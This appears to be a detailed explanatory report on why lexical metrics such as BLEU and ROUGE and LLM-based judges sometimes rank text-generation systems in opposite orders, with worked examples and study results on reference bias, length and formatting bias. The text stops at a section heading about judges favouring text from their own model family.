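# When automatic metrics and model judges disagree: what the conflict shows and how to resolve it

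## Lexical scores, model judges and what counts as a disagreement

Automatic evaluation uses a program instead of a human reader to score generated text, such as translations, summaries and chatbot replies. Developers rely on it because they compare systems constantly, and paying people to read thousands of outputs for every comparison is too expensive. Most automatic evaluation uses lexical scores or model judges. A lexical score is a number computed from the words or characters that an output shares with a reference, which is an example of a good answer, usually written by a person. A model judge is a language model prompted to rate an output, compare two outputs or answer questions about one.

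Lexical scores and model judges can both be used to rank systems on a test set, and sometimes the lexical score puts system S ahead of system T while the judge puts T ahead of S. In this report, an instrument is any procedure that assigns scores to outputs, and the target quality is the property the developer wants to measure, such as factual correctness or usefulness to the reader.

### How lexical scores work

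Most lexical scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. Padding an output tends to raise recall and trimming it tends to raise precision, so many scores combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

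BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, uses only precision. It calculates precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, with a cap so that repeating a matching word doesn't raise the score. It then multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, without which very short outputs would score best. For example, if a seven-word reference begins "The refund was approved", an output of just those four words has perfect precision for all four run lengths. The penalty is 1 when the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. In this example the penalty is 0.47, and the BLEU score is also 0.47 because the mean precision is 1.

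ROUGE was introduced in 2004 for summarization, where omissions are the main concern, and it originally measured recall. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Papers now commonly report F1 for all three. Other lexical scores include METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms; chrF, which counts matching character sequences; and token F1, which is the name for unigram F1 in question answering.

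Suppose the reference is "The refund was approved in three days", and two systems produce the outputs in this table.

| Score | A: "The refund was not approved in three days" | B: "It took three days to grant the refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram F1 (ROUGE-1) | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Bigram F1 (ROUGE-2) | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.50 | 0 |

Output A contains all seven words of the reference and one more, so its precision is 7/8 and its recall is 1. Output B shares only "the", "refund", "three" and "days" with the reference, so its precision is 4/8 and its recall is 4/7. Its BLEU is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference (some versions of BLEU smooth such zeros away). A scores higher on every metric in the table, but only B is true. The extra "not" adds just one unmatched word to A, while accurate rewording leaves half of B's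 words unmatched. The metrics give "not" no more weight than "in".

Learned metrics return a number and take no instructions, like lexical scores, but they can recognize a paraphrase, as judges can. BERTScore represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network derives from the word and its context, and measures how close the two texts' embeddings are, so "grant" can earn credit for "approved". BLEURT and COMET add training on human ratings, and one version of COMET needs no reference. Learned metrics may still get the refund case wrong, because a sentence and its negation can have similar embeddings, as *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) notes. They are also less transparent than lexical scores. A developer can trace a lexical score back to the matching words, whereas *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues,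 2021) describes pretrained metrics as black boxes whose odd behavior is hard to diagnose.

### How model judges work

A model judge is a language model plus a prompt, and changing either changes the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the basic formats. In single rating, the judge receives one output and returns a number on a scale. In pairwise choice, it receives two outputs and returns the better one or a tie. Single ratings can miss small differences and tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model. Pairwise choice picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the verdicts are sensitive to the order of the answers. To reduce this order effect, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, asked for every verdict twice, with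 the order swapped, and counted a win only when the judge picked the same system both times.

The rest of the prompt matters at least as much. A judge given only the two refund sentences cannot tell which is true, because both are fluent and plausible. If the prompt includes the reference or the source (here, the customer's file), the judge can check the sentences against it. In Zheng and colleagues' test on ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. Those rates are for a 2023 model, but newer judges still depend on the prompt, as *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) illustrates. The study was supposed to count falsehoods that models asserted, but its scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including a model's report of a teammate's mistake. Labels from three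 capable judges showed the same error under the same scoring.

Another format is a yes/no checklist. The developer breaks the target quality into questions, such as "Does the text say that the company approved the refund?" and "Does it say that this took three days?", and the score is the share of yes answers. Output B gets a yes on both questions, while Output A gets a no on at least the first. A checklist makes it easy to see what an output lost, but it doesn't measure anything its questions leave out.

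### What counts as a reversal

Take systems S and T and give both the same test inputs. Let ΔL be the mean lexical score of S minus the mean lexical score of T, and let ΔJ be the same difference in the judge's scores. A reversal is a case in which the two differences have opposite signs:

ΔL × ΔJ < 0

BLEU usually pools its counts over the whole test set, so its pooled score replaces the mean. For a pairwise judge, a win for S counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the difference is the average minus 0.5. The definition ignores the size of the differences. It also uses observed differences. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) distinguishes these from the true differences that an unlimited test set would give.

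Kocmi and colleagues applied the same sign test to metrics and human raters over 3,344 pairs of translation systems. BLEU agreed with the raters on which system was better 74.6% of the time, and COMET 83.4%. The researchers advised against using BLEU, but 81.5% of the machine translation papers in a survey covering 2020 to 2025, discussed below, report it.

A reversal is not the same thing as a low correlation between two instruments. Six invented outputs make the difference plain.

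| Input | S: lexical score | S: judge's rating | T: lexical score | T: judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |

The metric and the judge rank the two systems' mean scores in opposite order. Yet their scores correlate perfectly (+1) within each system, and at 0.66 when all six outputs are pooled. When only the two outputs for the same input are compared, the correlation is −1. A metric can therefore correlate well with the judge and still not help in choosing between S and T. Papers also group scores differently. *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that the yearly metrics competition at the WMT translation conference changed its grouping method more than once.

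These correlations are item-level, meaning they are calculated from scores for single outputs. A reversal is system-level, because it concerns averages over a test set. Errors on single items can cancel in an average if they are unrelated to which system wrote the output. If they depend on the system, adding items makes the average more precise but does not correct it.

Han and Kim measured agreement at both levels with five current models as judges. The models re-judged 4,000 battles among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Item-level agreement with the votes was low throughout, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). System-level agreement varied widely between judges. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put only two in the opposite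 order to the human ranking, while GPT-6 Luna's put 15. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure was not corrected for chance, so it is not directly comparable with Han and Kim's kappa. Still, a developer could not have inferred from it that changing the judge would reorder the systems.

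### How often the question arises

The broadest evidence comes from Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a meta-analysis of 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three language models extracted the evaluation methods from each paper, and human annotators checked a sample. About 95% of the papers use automatic metrics, a category that includes lexical scores and learned metrics. Model judges went from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, the year in which they overtook human evaluation at 43%. Yang and colleagues did not count reversals. But if the 95% holds for 2025 as well, at least four papers in ten that year used both an automatic metric and a judge, and each of those had the opportunity for one. (The count of judges is the firmer of the two. On whether a paper used a judge, the extraction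 matched the annotators 95% of the time, against 75% for automatic metrics.)

Few of these papers give readers enough information to interpret a conflict. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, or roughly a third of those that used a model judge, compare the judge with people. The problem is worse for metrics, because most papers never name the quality a metric is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators look for such a statement in 50 papers with 183 uses of a metric, and both annotators found one for 21% of the uses. For BLEU the share was 12%, and papers named different qualities, including coherence, relevance and content retention. It is hard to tell whether a judge's rating contradicts a BLEU gain when the paper doesn't say what BLEU is meant to measure.

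Asking a model judge to score a specific quality does not make its scores for that quality trustworthy. In papers that report correlations between judges and people, the median is moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and for coherence, and the correlations vary widely.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which an instrument gives the same score when someone repeats the measurement. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, use the standard model from educational testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores, across systems, that comes from the true scores. In one of their examples, the METEOR scores of 17 summarizers had a standard deviation of 0.38 (after normalization) and a reliability of 0.966. The expected error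 is therefore 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07, and a smaller gap between two systems deserves little attention. What counts as acceptable reliability is partly a matter of taste. Xiao and colleagues cite 0.9 as the conventional mark, while *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accepts 0.7.

ROUGE always gives the same output the same score, so its only random error comes from the choice of test items. A model judge can also change its verdict between runs. Han and Kim ran each judge three times on about 500 battles. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every battle, while Luna did so on 81% of them.

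Validity is the degree to which differences in a score reflect differences in the target quality, and a reliable score can still lack it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test for validity with two kinds of edit. A valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the target quality alone, and change when an edit alters that quality, even if the edit is a single word. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. With the judges set to be comparably steady, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, so a test of consistency alone would have passed these judges.

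The refund example also fails this test. Inserting "not" reverses the meaning but lowers unigram F1 by only 0.07, while rewording the sentence without changing its meaning lowers it by 0.47.

Evaluators gather evidence of validity by checking for two narrower properties. Convergent validity means that different instruments for the same quality agree. Discriminant validity means that scores for different qualities differ when the qualities do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two properties as the core of construct validity. An instrument can have fair convergent validity but little discriminant validity. Xiao and colleagues found that G-Eval, an early judge running on GPT-4, produced "coherence" scores that correlated at 0.65 with expert ratings of coherence and at 0.75 with expert ratings of fluency, so the scores did not measure coherence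 specifically. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the weak correlations on single qualities that Yang and colleagues collected suggest that the problem persists. A table that crosses several qualities with several methods tests both properties at once.

### Five readings of a reversal

We can write each observed difference as a sum, ΔL = qL + bL + eL and ΔJ = qJ + bJ + eJ, where q is the real difference between the two systems in the quality that the instrument tracks, b is a persistent bias toward one system, and e is random error. ΔL and ΔJ can then have opposite signs in five ways.

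- Noise. The systems are nearly equal, and e decides the sign. This is common even with human raters. Han and Kim had about 120 votes for each pair of systems, and for 10 of their 33 pairs the votes did not establish a winner.
- A faulty lexical score, in which bL outweighs the real difference, as with the refund. When Wei and Jia took apart the errors of ROUGE-4 on older summarizers, it had picked the wrong system in about 30% of pairs, and nearly all of that was bias. Current models paraphrase more freely, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason to trust word overlap less now.
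- A faulty judge. The teammate errors are a case in point, because the miscounted statements were more common under one of the conditions being compared. The mistake therefore tilted the comparison instead of merely blurring it.
- Two different qualities, both measured correctly. S may have better coverage, meaning that it expresses more of the required content, while T has better faithfulness, meaning that it avoids statements that contradict the source or lack support in it. Then qL and qJ really do have opposite signs, and neither instrument is wrong.
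- Tuning. The developers of one system trained it, or selected among versions of it, to score well on one of the instruments. The score rose and the target quality did not follow.

We can't tell from the reversal alone which of these holds, because it gives us only two numbers and there are six unknowns. A larger test set reduces the noise, e, but leaves b and q unchanged. Han and Kim found this in practice. Of the 23 pairs on which people had a clear preference, there were 16 where up to 100 verdicts from Luna did not reliably recover it, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell short on eight. Trusting the judge because it is newer means assuming that bJ is small, which is what we are trying to find out.

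The same algebra applies when the instruments agree. If bL and bJ favor the same system, the signs can match even though both instruments are wrong. A judge prompted only to rate how closely an output resembles the reference might well favor the false refund sentence, as unigram F1 does.

Han and Kim tested how well requiring a second judge to agree screens out wrong conclusions. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs with a clear human preference and were right on 22, so checking one against the other did not catch the error they shared. Pairing either of them with Luna removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions, but all three judges shared the seventh, and only eight pairs were left with a conclusion. Without human votes, a developer could not have known whether the second judge was removing errors.

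Even scores that agree with human labels can do so for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, not their meaning. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues published to validate judges.

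## How lexical scores come to prefer the worse model

A lexical score ranks the worse system higher when its errors mainly penalize the better one. This happens when the two systems differ in a way that affects word overlap but not quality. For example, one may paraphrase more freely or write longer answers. That difference produces the persistent bias bL.

### One reference, many correct wordings

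A reference records one way of saying something. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when an event starts, where the reference is "14:00", a model answers "2 PM", and token F1 is 0. "Inexpensive" also scores 0 against "cheap". In longer texts, rewording loses only part of the score, as with the refund sentence, but the loss recurs in sentence after sentence. A system that happens to phrase things as the reference writer did loses very little.

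A translation experiment in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) produced a complete reversal of this kind. GPT-5.2, a fairly recent model, translated four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, using four types of prompt. The baseline prompt only stated the task. The others gave the model the role of a specialist translator, told it where the text had appeared, or combined role and context in a short brief. Each prompt came in three languages, so each type produced 12 translations. Two annotators with professional experience marked the errors and settled their disagreements through discussion. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 per error, depending on severity.

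| Prompt | BLEU | BERTScore | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.8 | 0.724 | 7.84 |
| Context | 48.4 | 0.720 | 8.30 |
| Role | 48.3 | 0.714 | 8.35 |
| Brief | 46.6 | 0.705 | 8.66 |

The two metrics rank the prompts in the opposite order to the annotators. The human scores for context and role are too close to separate, but the brief's lead over the other three prompts is statistically significant. Translations from the brief averaged 0.5 major style errors, against 2.0 for the baseline.

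Lai and Li attribute the reversal to the use of a single reference. They say the brief steered the model toward a register that suits Chinese readers but differs from the reference translation's, which reduced word overlap. This is plausible, but they did not test it with a second reference. The annotators also used the reference as their benchmark for register, which counts somewhat against the idea that the better translations departed from it in register.

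"Worse" here refers mostly to style, which accounted for 77% of the marked errors. The baseline was the only prompt that produced no mistranslations, while each of the others produced three across its 12 translations. A publisher who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to reject BLEU's choice. The study also covers only four articles, and the researchers did not keep the records needed to calculate how well the annotators agreed.

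### Learning to write like the references

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the task, here inputs paired with references. Each step makes the reference's exact words more probable. The model may learn what to include, but it also learns whatever else the references share, such as a stock opening or a typical length.

Suppose a company's reference summaries of support tickets all begin with "Customer reports that", and one of them reads "Customer reports that the router drops its connection every evening". A fine-tuned model writes the same sentence but with "morning" instead of "evening". Its summary is wrong but has a unigram F1 of 0.90. A prompted model that has never seen the references writes "The router goes offline every evening", which is correct but scores only 0.50. Adding "Customer reports that" to the start of the correct summary would raise its score to 0.74 without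 telling the reader anything useful.

Even a few examples in a prompt can have this effect. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. They tested it with and without five example answers in the prompt, and labeled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L F1 was at least 0.3. By that measure the examples raised accuracy from 7.8% to 20.9%, but by a model judge's labels accuracy fell slightly, from 39.0% to 35.8%. The examples were bare answers such as "Paris", so they showed Mistral the format of the references but gave it no information about the questions.

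*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) offers more direct evidence from translation, with human ratings of two versions of one English–German system. The developers optimized one version for BLEU against standard references and the other for BLEU against references that people had reworded. On a new test set with standard references, the first version scored 45.0 and the second 39.8. But human raters gave the second version the higher quality score, 4.72 against 4.27, and it also led on fluency, 63.8% to 27.2%. The first version gained its five-point BLEU advantage by matching the style of the references, which made its translations worse.

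### Length inside the formulas

Lexical scores also depend directly on length. If an output uses every word in the reference and then adds correct details that the reference lacks, the added length limits the score it can reach, even though the output contains no mistakes.

| Output length relative to the reference | Highest recall | Highest F1 | Highest BLEU, single words only |
|---|---|---|---|
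| Half | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Five times | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Recall never falls when an output gets longer. F1 and BLEU peak when the output is as long as the reference, and BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the scores of short outputs especially sharply. Two developers could therefore rank a terse model and a wordy one in opposite orders from the same outputs because one reports ROUGE recall and the other reports F1.

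The effect is strongest when references are short. Janiak and colleagues quote a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". Only one of the reply's 12 words matches, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. With their threshold of 0.3, any answer of more than five words fails against a one-word reference, even if it is correct.

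da Rocha Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, found a reversal that fits this pattern. They asked four models 50 questions in Portuguese, mostly about the ocean and the climate, and told them to answer in one short sentence. GPT-4o gave concise answers. Sabiá-3, a model developed for Portuguese, tended to write more. ROUGE-L put GPT-4o ahead by 0.50 to 0.39, but human raters scored Sabiá-3 higher on correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. The widest gap was in completeness, at 4.70 against 3.95 out of 5. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, also rated Sabiá-3's answers above its own on everything except clarity, where it gave every answer full marks.

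The two models had the same BERTScore recall, 0.80, but Sabiá-3's precision was 0.75 against GPT-4o's 0.82. Sabiá-3's answers covered the reference as well as GPT-4o's did and lost points only for what they added. Whether ROUGE's ranking is wrong depends on the application, since Sabiá-3 ignored the instruction to be brief. GPT-4o may be the better choice for a product with room for one short sentence.

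### Hallucination detectors that detected length

Errors in a lexical score can spread to other research when researchers use the score to label answers as right or wrong. This has happened in tests of hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model has made up an answer. Some detectors use the probability the model assigned to its own words (perplexity), and others check whether repeated answers to the same question agree in meaning (semantic entropy). To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have counted an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score was low.

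Janiak and colleagues tested detectors against ROUGE labels and again against labels from a judge, GPT-4o-mini. The table gives AUROC results for Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, without sample answers in the prompt. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detectors Eigenscore and eRank analyze the model's internal activations.

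| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Changing the labels moves semantic entropy from last place in this table to first. Perplexity's score drops the most of any published detector in the study. The paper reports this drop as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure; relative to the starting value, it is 31%. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the study, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on a set of trivia questions.

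Answer length explains most of the pattern. The rule in the top row, which flags long answers, beats every detector under ROUGE labels because those labels largely reflect length. Detectors that track length therefore look good too. Eigenscore, for example, had a 0.89 correlation with length for Mistral. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

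Length is still a clue, since wrong answers did tend to be longer. With judge labels and sample answers in the prompt, the average length of several answers to the same question reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, the best length rule scored 0.751 and the best detector 0.784. Such small gains over length are not enough to show that a complex detector recognizes falsehood.

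All of this assumes that the judge's labels are better than ROUGE's, so Janiak and colleagues compared both with human labels. Three volunteers labeled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and agreed well with one another (kappa 0.80). ROUGE and the judge each flagged 96% of the answers the volunteers considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, against 74% for the judge. The researchers had selected answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers is probably higher than 40%.

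The labels also change which of the two answering models looks better. Llama scores higher accuracy under ROUGE in all six combinations of dataset and prompt. Mistral scores higher under the judge in four of the six, although two of those leads are under half a percentage point. The clearest reversal is on NQ-Open with sample answers, where Llama leads 28.1% to 20.9% under ROUGE but Mistral leads 35.8% to 29.2% under the judge.

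### A word that changes the meaning

Paraphrase and length lower the scores of good outputs. Bad outputs can also score well because every word has equal weight, as with the extra "not" in the refund example. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, "Sarah completed the project" gets an F1 of 0.75 even though the reference names John.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn pointed out that leaving out a content word lowers a BLEU score no more than leaving out a function word such as "the". In a real example they give, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, was going to boycott a conference. One system's translation left out the boycott. Another kept it, with the words "will not attend". The faulty translation matched 27 single words and 20 word pairs in the references, and the good one matched 24 and 19. The good one had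 two more matching four-word runs, so their overall overlap was broadly similar. On a five-point scale for how much of the meaning came through, two raters gave the faulty translation 3 and 2 and the good one 5 and 4.

Word order also has only a limited effect on BLEU scores. BLEU accounts for it by matching runs of words, so you can cut a translation wherever two neighboring words don't form a matching pair and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A translation of k words with b matching pairs has (k − b)! such arrangements. For one 18-word sentence with 10 matching pairs, that gives 8!, or 40,320, versions with at least as many matches as the original, most of them gibberish. Systems aren't designed to produce such output, but the calculation shows that translations of widely varying quality can get the same BLEU score.

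This leniency reverses the ranking of two systems when one stays close to the reference's phrasing but gets details wrong, while the other gets them right in its own words. The leniency also occurs in specialized subjects. *Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe et al., 2025) compared automatic metrics with expert ratings of answers about botany and found critical errors or omissions in answers that the metrics scored highly.

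### Two rankings of agent memory systems

Several of these mechanisms can act at once. Jiang and colleagues compared six memory systems for AI agents. Such a system stores what users said in earlier conversations and retrieves it when the agent needs it. They tested the systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about conversations that run over many sessions, and scored the answers by token F1 and by a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The judge used three grading prompts taken from earlier work on three of the systems. The table gives each score with its rank in brackets.

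| System | Token F1 | Judge, MAGMA prompt | Judge, Nemori prompt | Judge, SimpleMem prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 (1) | 0.602 (2) | 0.781 (1) | 0.649 (2) |
| MAGMA | 0.467 (2) | 0.670 (1) | 0.741 (2) | 0.665 (1) |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 (3) | 0.553 (3) | 0.589 (3) | 0.552 (3) |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 (4) | 0.294 (5) | 0.298 (5) | 0.289 (5) |
| AMem | 0.116 (5) | 0.480 (4) | 0.512 (4) | 0.482 (4) |
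| MemSkill | 0.082 (6) | 0.221 (6) | 0.220 (6) | 0.127 (6) |

F1 and the judge rank most of the systems in the same order, disagreeing on one or two of the 15 possible pairs, depending on the prompt. They disagree about AMem and SimpleMem under all three prompts. The judge scores AMem about 0.2 higher, but SimpleMem's F1 is more than twice AMem's. Jiang and colleagues explain that AMem gives coherent answers in its own words, whereas SimpleMem reproduces surface wording but has trouble putting together complex answers.

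Their examples of lexical failures don't identify the systems that produced them, but the averages allow a rough check. With the Nemori prompt, the judge marks 51% of AMem's answers right. Those right answers would average an F1 of only about 0.23 even if the wrong ones shared no words with the references. An answer that contains the whole reference but is nearly eight times as long gets the same score, so wordiness could explain AMem's low F1 as well as paraphrase could. SimpleMem has an F1 of 0.268 with only 30% of its answers marked right, so either its right answers match the references almost word for word or its wrong answers also share many words with them.

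Both possibilities fit the claim that F1 ranks the pair in the wrong order, but the claim also requires the judge to be right, and Jiang and colleagues report no human check of the judge. They point instead to the similar rankings under the three prompts. This similarity is evidence of reliability but little evidence of validity, because one model did all the grading and the prompts are all lenient. Under the Nemori prompt, for example, the judge is supposed to accept an answer that conveys the same "meaning or topic" as the reference, so a long answer that mentions the right topic without answering the question could pass.

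First place is even less certain, because MAGMA ranks first under its own prompt and SimpleMem's, while Nemori ranks first under its own prompt and on F1. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison also built MAGMA. Having people read a few dozen answers from each system would do more to settle either dispute than trying a fourth prompt.

### The earlier cases and what has changed

In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, human raters ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had edited that entry, while the other six came from similar statistical systems, most of them tuned on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU accounted for 87% of the variance in adequacy ratings among those six, but only 14% when they included the edited entry. They also compared Systran, a rule-based system, with two statistical systems, and found that BLEU greatly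 underestimated Systran's quality. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) examines the reference translations. Human translators tend to carry over the source text's word order and phrasing, a style known as translationese, and references in that style favor systems that translate the same way. In 2022, Goyal, Li and Durrett reported that readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries even though these scored low on ROUGE.

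The 2006 paper still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems of the same type. That advice no longer looks safe, because Lai and Li compared GPT-5.2 only with itself and found that changing the prompt was enough to reverse the BLEU ranking. The outputs need to be similar in style, and with current models style can change from one prompt to the next. Learned metrics have brought some improvement since then, as Kocmi and colleagues' comparison of COMET with BLEU showed. But Lai and Li's result shows that a learned metric can be wrong in the same way as BLEU when both depend on the same reference. In the hallucination study, BERTScore matched the judge's labels less well than ROUGE did.

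### Adding references

The usual remedy is to collect more references, so that an output can match any of several wordings. Freitag and colleagues tested this on 22 English–German systems from the 2019 WMT competition. They commissioned a second professional translation of the test set, then had linguists reword both translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties, we can use it to calculate how many pairs of systems BLEU and the human raters ranked in opposite orders.

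| References for BLEU | Kendall's τ | Reversed pairs, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 | 32 |
| Second translation | 0.76 | 28 |
| Both translations | 0.75 | 29 |
| Reworded original | 0.79 | 24 |
| Both reworded versions | 0.79 | 24 |
| All four | 0.75 | 29 |

Scoring against one reworded reference ranked the systems better than scoring against all four references together. The two ordinary translations share the same translationese, so using both keeps the bias. The reworded versions produce fewer matches, and the ordinary translations already supply most of those, so adding the reworded versions changes little. Raters judged the reworded reference slightly less accurate than the original, 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100, yet scoring against it ranked the systems better, so higher reference quality does not explain the improvement.

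Rewording the references therefore removes some of the bias against systems that write naturally, but it still left 24 pairs in the wrong order. It also leaves all words weighted equally. An output with a stray "not" can still contain every word of the reference it contradicts, however many other references are added. Extra references can even create new false matches. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that if one reference translates a source word as "carry" and another translates it as "take", a translation that uses both gets credit twice.

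## How model judges come to prefer the worse model

A model judge can recognize a correct paraphrase, so it avoids the main error of lexical scores. But it responds to features that have little to do with quality, such as length and layout, and it can only check facts against what its prompt contains. If one of two systems writes longer or neater answers, or fails in ways the judge can't detect, the judge's persistent bias bJ favors that system.

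### Length

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges tended to favor longer answers. Whether newer judges still do depends on how you measure that preference. Two studies from 2026 tested the same five models, among others, and got very different results.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) made 50 pairs of answers, each containing an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) correlated the difference in length between ordinary MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict.

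| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including spring 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found no correlation above 0.011. They conclude that length bias is now small, at least under the one prompt they used.

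The models are the same, so the difference probably comes from the tests. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length. A long answer may be thorough or rambling, and the two effects can cancel out in a correlation. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, but there are only 50, and the five models date from 2024 and 2025. On those pairs, Llama and Claude Sonnet 4 would rank a wordy system and a terse one in opposite orders. Content still affected all five models' choices. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer stopped partway, and every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

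### Formatting and fluency

Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik showed judges the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and in plain prose, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. The bias toward markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If there were no ties, +0.76 would mean the markdown version won 88% of the pairs.

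Two annotators compared 30 of the pairs to check whether markdown is simply easier to read, which would justify the judges' preference for it. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With 30 pairs, chance could explain the gap between 57% and 73%, but not the gap between 57% and 97%.

A moderate style bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose S answers 100 prompts in markdown and T answers them in plain prose. The answers are equally good on 70 prompts, T's is better on 20 and S's is better on 10. The judge gets all 30 real differences right but has a style bias of +0.40 toward markdown on the other 70. This gives S 28 more wins than T on the equal prompts, which outweighs T's real lead of 10, so S scores 59%. Any bias above about 0.14 would have put S ahead, and this threshold is lower when the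 two systems are closer in quality.

Fluency can mislead a judge in the same way. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a confident, authoritative tone among the things judges reward even when the content is wrong. But a judge with a reference and separate scores for form and content can tell them apart. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models reply to a pilot and used GPT-5.5 to rate the replies from 1 to 5. On 180 replies that an expert also rated, GPT-5.5 gave an average of 4.43 for the use of callsigns and 2.89 for correctness. The expert gave 4.86 and 3.79, so both found that the models sounded more like controllers than they acted like them. (The expert could see the judge's scores, which may have pulled the two closer together.)

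### Text from the judge's own family

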